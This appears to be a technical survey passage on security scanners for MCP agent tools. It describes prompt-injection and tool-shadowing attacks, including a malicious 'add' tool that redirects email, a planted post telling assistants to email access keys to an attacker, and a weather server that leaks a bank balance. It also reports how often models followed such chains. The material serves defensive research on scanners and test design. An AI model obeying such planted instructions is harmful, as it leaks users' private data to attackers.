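A stricter scanner could label `add` as untrusted content, because a stranger runs its server and could return text instead of a number. TF001 still would not apply without a private data tool. If the scanner also labelled `send_email` as destructive, because nobody can recall a sent email, TF002 would apply. But it would then apply to anyone who has a mail tool and a server run by a stranger. The path it reported would also be wrong, because it would start with a call to `add`, which the attack doesn't need.

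The malicious text enters the context with the list of tools, before any tool is called. A scanner could represent this by adding each server's descriptions to the graph as a starting point and counting the user's own message as private data. The path would then run from the description of `add`, through the user's message, to `send_email`. A harmless calculator would produce the same path, so the scanner would still have to read the description to distinguish it from a malicious one.

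Real mail servers often read mail as well as send it. With broad labels, such a server completes TF001 by itself, so the user would get an alert with or without the malicious `add`. The alert would be about a real risk, but not the attack that was redirecting the emails.

The opposite case is a toxic flow in which every description is honest. In an example from *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a user has tools for reading a social media site, reading local files and sending email. The user asks for recent posts about a security conference. An attacker has published a post on that subject with instructions for AI assistants to run a supposed diagnostic, which involves reading a configuration file containing access keys and emailing it to the attacker. The agent reads the post, and if it follows the instructions, it uses the other two tools as designed.

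A cross-reference check finds nothing here because no description mentions another server's tool. The descriptions contain no suspicious instructions either, and each server does what its developer promised. TF001 still raises an alert based on the three labels.

| Installed tools | Cross-reference check | File read plus network out | TF001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious `add`, `send_email` | Alert | No alert | No alert |
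| File reader, `send_email` | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Social media reader, file reader, `send_email` | No alert | Alert | Alert |

A user who wants protection against both attacks therefore needs both kinds of check.

### How common the parts are

*Parasites in the Toolchain* found threat-relevant tools in 370 servers (27.2 percent). Of these, 128 had external ingestion tools, 155 had privacy access tools and 96 had network access tools. Only two had all three capabilities needed for a complete chain.

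That number is low partly because of how the researchers labelled the tools. Their experiments used a Gmail server's `read_mail` as a source of untrusted content and its `send_mail` as the way out. Mail is also private, so a reviewer who labelled `read_mail` as a source of both untrusted content and private data would have counted Gmail as a complete chain. The researchers found ingestion tools on only three of the 54 communication and email servers, although anyone who knows an email address can send text to it.

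Combinations of servers are much more likely than single servers to complete a chain. If a user installed ten of the 1,360 servers at random, the chance that at least one of them had a complete chain by itself would be about 1.5 percent, while the chance that the ten together had all three capabilities would be about 21 percent. People choose servers for a purpose, so the real figure will differ. It will be higher in coding agents, which usually have built-in tools for reading files.

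The researchers also tested whether agents would carry out such chains. They built ten, nine of them from tools on different servers, and ran each ten times in Cursor, which they had set to make calls without asking the user. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, and worked eight times out of ten. The one that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planning tool and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is more likely to follow a chain if its tools have related functions.

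The choice of model mattered more. The researchers repeated the best chain in five applications with three versions of the attacker's text. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did not leak it in any of 75 runs each, but three fixed texts can't show that they would resist a more determined attacker. TF001 would have raised the same alert for all four models, because the alert means only that a path exists, and the model partly determines whether an attacker can use it.

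### A weather server and a bank balance

*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) demonstrated a leak between two servers in Claude Desktop. One was a simple server for the bank Monzo, connected to Croce's own account. The other was a weather server based on example code from MCP's official documentation, with fewer than 25 lines added.

The additions were a tool called `send_research_data`, which posts data to a web address, and an MCP prompt, which is a ready-made set of instructions that a server offers and the user calls up by name. The prompt presented the user's finances as useful for personalised weather advice, such as whether to take a taxi or public transport.

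When Croce called up the prompt, the agent found the balance tool on the banking server, called it, and passed the balance, his location and the time to `send_research_data`. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each call. Croce and South assumed, but did not test, that ordinary users would accept. Since the only user was one of the attackers, the demonstration shows that the sequence works if someone approves the calls.

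The attack meets the three conditions for tool shadowing, because the weather server's text caused a call to the banking server that the user had not asked for. Unlike in the email experiment, the data left through the attacker's own tool. The malicious instructions were also in a prompt, while rule E002, as worded, covers only references in tool descriptions.

TF001 would match the balance tool as private data and `send_research_data` as a public sink. Whether it raises an alert depends on how the scanner labels the forecast tool. If the scanner treats forecasts as trusted on the assumption that they come from a weather service the attacker doesn't control, no tool has the untrusted content label and the rule does not apply. If it labels everything from an unfamiliar server as untrusted, the rule raises an alert. The second choice is more sensible for a server that a stranger wrote.

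### Chord and tools that insert themselves into a task

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies malicious tools that claim to help with a legitimate tool so that the agent calls them just before or after it. For example, a YouTube search tool requires its input as a comma-separated list, and a malicious tool offers to prepare that list. Once the agent calls it, the malicious tool can collect data from other tools in the task (cross-tool harvesting) and can also alter that data (polluting). One of the paper's test tools posed as a checker of financial data and raised the stock prices in that data by 10 percent.

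Their scanner, Chord, tests whether an attacker could do this to a given legitimate tool. It uses a language model, GPT-4o by default, and has three stages:

1. The Hijacker writes two malicious tools for the target, one meant to run before it and one after. A test agent then receives five tasks that need the target. If the agent calls the malicious tool in fewer than three of them, the Hijacker improves the description and tries again.
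2. The Harvester adds a parameter that asks for data connected with the target tool, and checks over five runs whether the agent fills it in.
3. The Polluter changes either the data going into the target or the data coming out of it, again over five runs.

The researchers collected 281 tools from the repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents, and were able to configure and run 66 of the tools.

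| Framework | Tools tested | Hijacked | Harvested | Polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| Both | 66 | 50 | 48 | 45 |

The paper's totals of 75, 72 and 68 percent are all shares of the 66 tools, although the introduction presents the last two as shares of the hijacked tools. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in even one of five runs, but for more than half of the hijacked LangChain tools, the agent called the malicious tool in every run when the malicious tool was meant to go first.

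The researchers repeated the attacks on ten of the tools with four existing defences. The most effective was a filter that removes tools the task doesn't need. It reduced hijacking from 78 to 67 percent for tools that ran before the target and from 73 to 57 percent for those that ran after it, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool too.

Chord measures how easily an agent accepts a false helper for a tool, so its result for the YouTube search tool doesn't necessarily mean the developer made a mistake. Chord doesn't examine what a particular user has installed. The tests used LangChain and Llama-Index tools rather than MCP servers, though Li and colleagues argue that the attack also applies to MCP because MCP agents choose tools by their descriptions too.

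The attack exposes a weakness in how a scanner might label public sinks. A tool that formats a list doesn't look like a way to send data out, but if it runs on a stranger's server, the stranger receives every argument. A thorough scanner would label any tool that sends free text to an outside operator as a sink. If it also treated the tool's output as untrusted, any private data tool would complete TF001. This labeling describes the risk fairly, but it would raise an alert for almost everyone who combined a remote third-party tool with private data. Polluting falls outside both rules unless the false data leads to something irreversible, such as buying the wrong stock.

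### Enforcing similar rules during a run

A program that sits between the agent and its servers can apply such rules to the calls the agent actually makes. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each piece of data a list of the places it may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them were allowed to go and where the tool's own policy permits, so a summary of a confidential file and a public web page keeps the file's restrictions. In tests with five models on 82 tasks that the team designed, attacks succeeded in 25 to 68 percent of runs without ChainCaps and in 0 to 4.8 percent with it, and the agents still completed 96 to 100 percent of the harmless tasks. The protection depends on manifests, files in which someone declares what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked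 every attack and naive ones blocked only 27.3 percent, so ChainCaps has the same labelling problem as the scanners. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies explicit logical rules both when a tool is installed and at each call. One rule can block network access after the agent has read sensitive data, while still allowing it for an ordinary weather query. ToolGuardian judged all 20 test scenarios correctly at runtime, but so did two simpler versions, one based on risk scores and one on a language model, so the test was too easy to show which approach is best. Removing the rules about combinations of calls and about whether tools behave as declared lowered performance substantially.

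## What tests of scanners show about attacks between servers

A scanner can detect interference between servers only if it receives the tools of at least two servers together. Most published tests of MCP scanners give the scanner one server at a time, so a cross-reference check has no other server's tool names to look for, and a malicious calculator has no mail server to redirect. These tests can still measure how well a scanner finds poisoned descriptions or flawed code.

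### Eight scanners on 37,288 servers

In the largest test, Chen and colleagues collected server projects from ten marketplaces and package registries, got 37,288 of them running, and scanned each with eight scanners. The results have nine rows because Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has two modes, one that reads source code and one that probes the running server. The researchers checked precision by reviewing the alerts on 100 sampled servers. They checked recall on 38 servers affected by ten publicly recorded vulnerabilities, counting for each scanner only the servers it could process and the kinds of flaw it reports.

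| Scanner | Servers flagged | Reviewed alerts that were true | Known vulnerable servers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Scan (Snyk) | 45.9% | 22 of 78 | 16 of 32 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, source code | 43.3% | 49 of 86 | 16 of 34 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, running server | 61.0% | 13 of 125 | 2 of 34 |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 26.5% | 17 of 69 | 7 of 33 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | 80.0% | 56 of 123 | 26 of 35 |
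| MCPSafetyScanner | 0.5% | 57 of 77 | 0 of 26 |
| mcp-gateway | 2.6% | 31 of 32 | 0 of 35 |
| nova-proximity | 8.8% | 19 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-armor | 40.6% | 12 of 59 | 4 of 21 |

Of the scanned servers, 96.89 percent drew an alert from at least one of the eight scanners, and none drew alerts from all eight. The first figure reflects the number of scanners more than the state of the servers. If each scanner had flagged servers at random, at the rates in the table, together they would have flagged more than 98 percent.

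The scanners averaged 45.53 percent precision and 24.17 percent recall. Those with the highest precision found none of the known vulnerabilities. Of mcp-gateway's 32 reviewed alerts, 31 were correct, but it missed all 35 vulnerable servers it should have found.

The scanners also disagreed about which servers were risky. For each pair of scanners, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of servers flagged by either scanner that both had flagged. The average over all pairs was 15.66 percent. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because MCPSafetyScanner flagged 176 servers and MCPScan 28,220, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.6 percent. But the pair that agreed most, MCPScan and AI-Infra-Guard's probing mode, reached 47.8 percent, which is less than the roughly 53 percent expected if both had flagged servers at random at the same rates.

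Scanners that read only descriptions and schemas often mistook a capability for a vulnerability. Some reported leaked credentials because a tool had an input field called "token". They also missed an online shop server that passed unsafe outside content to the model, because its tool description looked harmless. A joint check that starts from the same labels would inherit these errors.

These results don't measure interference between servers, because each scan covered only one. The paper's categories would also hide it. Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard both have a label for tool shadowing, but Chen and colleagues counted these alerts as prompt injection, together with ordinary tool poisoning. Their list of Agent Scan codes includes E001, E003, TF001 and TF002, but not E002, the code for references to another server's tool.

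Agent Scan reported TF001, the toxic flow for data leaks, for 19.74 percent of servers scanned individually. At that rate, a random set of ten servers has an 89 percent chance of including at least one that raises the alert by itself. Applying the rule to all ten together would rarely change the result, so TF001 would be of little use in a test of joint detection that used such servers.

### 120 generated malicious servers

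*When MCP Servers Attack* sorts attacks into twelve categories, A1 to A12, by the part of the server that carries them, such as its tool descriptions, start-up code or outputs. To test scanners, the researchers wrote a generator that assembles servers from a stock of parts. The stock included five malicious launch commands, seven malicious pieces of start-up code, and ten malicious and 30 benign tools, as well as malicious and benign prompts and resources (data that a server offers). They used it to generate 120 malicious servers, ten for each category.

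The three categories shared ten malicious tools, or about three each, so the ten servers in a category were not ten independent attacks. Many of them probably contained the same attack and differed only in the harmless parts around it.

Invariant Labs' mcp-scan caught four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard, which used GPT-4o to read the code and configuration, caught many more, at a cost of about 50 cents and ten minutes per server. Five of the categories include attacks that involve a second server:

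| Category | Attack that involves a second server | Caught by AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| A1, server metadata | A server takes a name that makes it look like the genuine one, such as `official-paypal-server` beside `paypal-mcp-server` | 0 of 10 |
| A4, tool metadata | A tool imitates another server's tool, or claims that it must run after every other tool | 4 of 10 |
| A6, tool output | A result tells the agent to pass data to another tool, such as email | 2 of 10 |
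| A7, resource metadata | A resource imitates another server's resource | 0 of 10 |
| A10, prompt metadata | A prompt imitates one from a trusted server | 5 of 10 |

AI-Infra-Guard caught 11 of these 50 servers, compared with 52 of the 60 in categories A2, A3, A5, A8, A9 and A11. This gap doesn't show that attacks between servers are harder to detect. The five categories in the table rely on misleading text, while most of the other six put the harm in code or launch commands, which AI-Infra-Guard analyzes well. The five also include attacks that need only one server, such as a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health data, and the paper does not report their results separately.

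None of the attacks in the table shadows a tool through a description. The imitations and the tool whose instructions require it to run after the others all bring calls to the attacker's server. The A6 attack is shadowing if the email tool belongs to another server, but the attack's instructions arrive in a tool's result. The scanners also examined each generated server separately, so they could not compare any of them with the genuine PayPal server.

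The researchers tested no harmless servers, so the results contain no false alarm rate. A scanner that flagged everything would have caught all 120.

### Two tool-name shadows in 33 servers

Cankurt, whose review of Cisco's scanner found mostly false alarms, also ran mcp-scan on the same 33 servers and published the results on his website, AppSec Santa. The scan produced 37 findings, 33 of which were "mutations", meaning that a tool's definition changed between two requests in a row. Cankurt judged all the mutations harmless. Every server had one, so the alert can't help a user choose between servers.

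Two more findings concerned tools that could send data out, and the last two were "tool name shadows". Cankurt explains these as name collisions, in which two servers offer a tool with the same name. He may have misread them, since Invariant's published issue codes include a rule for cross-references but none for duplicate names. He does not name the tools involved. Either kind of alert requires a second server for comparison, so mcp-scan was presumably scanning several servers together.

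This was one person's test, and it had no planted attacks, so it can't show what mcp-scan missed. Cankurt also tested a third scanner, mcp-audit, but kept its targets in separate configurations because, he argues, combining them would have produced toxic flows that no real user has. This is a sensible precaution for estimating how common such flows are, but a test of whether a scanner can detect interference has to combine servers.

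### Other tests and the missing pair

Smaller evaluations have the same limit. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner, mcp-sec-audit, on poisoned tool descriptions from the MCPTox benchmark, and it detected 367 of 491 samples. The paper also used nine vulnerable servers, each with a different kind of flaw, such as exposed secrets or a name resembling a popular package, but shadowing was not among the flaws listed. Huang and colleagues tested Connor on one server at a time, and Li and Gao screened registry servers one by one. Yang and colleagues tested hosts and runtime protections, not scanners. The SkillReact audit examined pairs of skills, but it judged whether the two had risky capabilities, not whether one changed the use of the other.

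None of these evaluations tests scanners on a shadowing server paired with a trusted one. *MCP security scanners compared*, from the small website Agentic AI Secured, comes closer. Its test cases, last updated in June 2026, are a description with a hidden instruction, a tool that requests too much file access, a server with a duplicate tool name, and a clean control. A scanner passes a case only if it flags the planted risk and leaves the control alone. This is a better rule than counting detections, but the duplicate-name case again tests only for a name collision, and one case of each kind is too few to compare scanners.

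### Matched sets

A fair test of joint detection would use sets of servers as its cases. The tester could take one attack, such as the `add` tool that redirects email, and build three more sets that each change one thing. The table shows how three simple scanners would do, assuming that the mail server can only send:

| Installed servers | Does one server interfere with the other? | Check of each description's wording | Search for other servers' tool names | File read plus network out |
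|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious `add`, mail server | Yes | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| Malicious `add`, map server | No | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Honest `add`, mail server | No | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Report tool whose description says its files are small enough for `send_email`, mail server | No | No alert | Alert | No alert |

Each scanner gets three of the four sets right but makes a different mistake, which a single accuracy figure of 75 percent would hide. A scanner that raised an alert for every set would get only one right, although it would have a perfect score on a test that contained only the first set. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* found this behavior in a real product, a runtime rule engine that flagged every session, with or without tampering.

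The set with the map server shows whether the scanner's verdict depends on the target tool being present. If the scanner still raises the alert without the mail server, it is reacting to the text of `add` alone. The map server should have as many tools as the mail server it replaces. Otherwise, a scanner that raises more alerts for larger sets could appear to respond to the missing tool. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in single servers, matched its benign servers to the vulnerable ones by language and number of tools for a similar reason.

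The honest `add` rules out the possibility that the mail server caused the alert, or that the scanner flags any unfamiliar server beside a mail tool. The report tool rules out the possibility that the scanner treats every mention of another server's tool as an attack. The report tool's description has to be a plain statement, because suggesting that the agent email each report could itself change what the agent does.

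The test should also include pairs of tool sets that contain the same suspicious text but differ in the tools around it. For example, both sets could include the database tool's instruction to call `list_tables` first, with `list_tables` on the same server in one set and on another company's server in the other. A scanner that checks each tool alone gets exactly half of such cases right. A higher score is evidence that the scanner considers the other tools.

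### Scores for tools and for sets

The alert for the malicious `add` beside the map server is only partly a mistake, because the user should still remove the tool. The test can account for this by scoring two things separately: whether a user should trust each tool, and whether any server's text in the set changes how the agent uses another server's tool. The scanner that checks wording would then get credit for flagging `add` as untrustworthy in both sets and lose a point for reporting interference in the set with the map server.

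Per-tool scores alone can be very misleading for large tool sets. If an agent has 96 tools and one is malicious, a scanner that never raises an alert classifies 95 of them correctly, or 99 percent, but misses the only attack. A scanner with a false alarm rate of 1 percent per tool would raise at least one false alarm in about 62 percent of clean sets of that size, if its errors were independent.

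When a scanner is scored per tool set, an alert should count as a detection only if it identifies both the responsible text and the affected tool. Otherwise, a scanner that raised only TF001 for the mail server would get credit for catching the redirected email. *When MCP Servers Attack* used a similar rule, ignoring reports of issues unrelated to the planted attack.

The tester should also run each scanner on the servers separately and then on all of them together. Any alert that appears only in the combined scan comes from joint analysis. If both runs give the same alerts for every attack, the scanner has shown no joint detection, even if its documentation describes its rules as cross-server.

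### Checking the answers

The tester needs evidence that each planted attack works and that each honest control is harmless. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test framework for MCP servers, shows one way to get it. The framework combines a task, a type of attack and a version of the user's request, runs them against one or more servers, records the protocol messages and checks the resulting behaviour with objective validators. Running the four sets this way, with mock tools in place of the real ones, would show whether the email's recipient changed. This keeps the test from penalising a scanner for ignoring an attack that no model follows, or for flagging an "honest" note that does alter another tool's use.

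The planted attacks should vary, and the variants of cross-server shadowing in *MCP-38* are a useful starting point. The tester should separately score attacks that may leave no trace in descriptions, such as instructions in tool results. People other than the scanner's developers should write the attacks. Connor, for example, missed a far larger share of other researchers' malicious servers than of its own team's.

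Planted sets do not show how a scanner performs on the sets people actually install. To measure that, a tester would have to collect real configurations and review by hand a sample of the alerts and some sets that drew none. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security survey of MCP servers, checked its own scanner this way. Reviewers judged 294 findings and 120 files with no findings against written rules, counting undecidable findings as false positives. Precision was 56 percent overall, ranging from 17 percent for flaws that depend on how the code later uses a value to 93 percent for flaws with a narrow, recognisable pattern. Interference between servers is more like the first kind, since the effect of a sentence in a tool description depends on what else the agent has installed.

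Even two reviewers can't examine many sets, so a clean result is only limited evidence. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 20 honest sets, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 honest sets without a false alarm.
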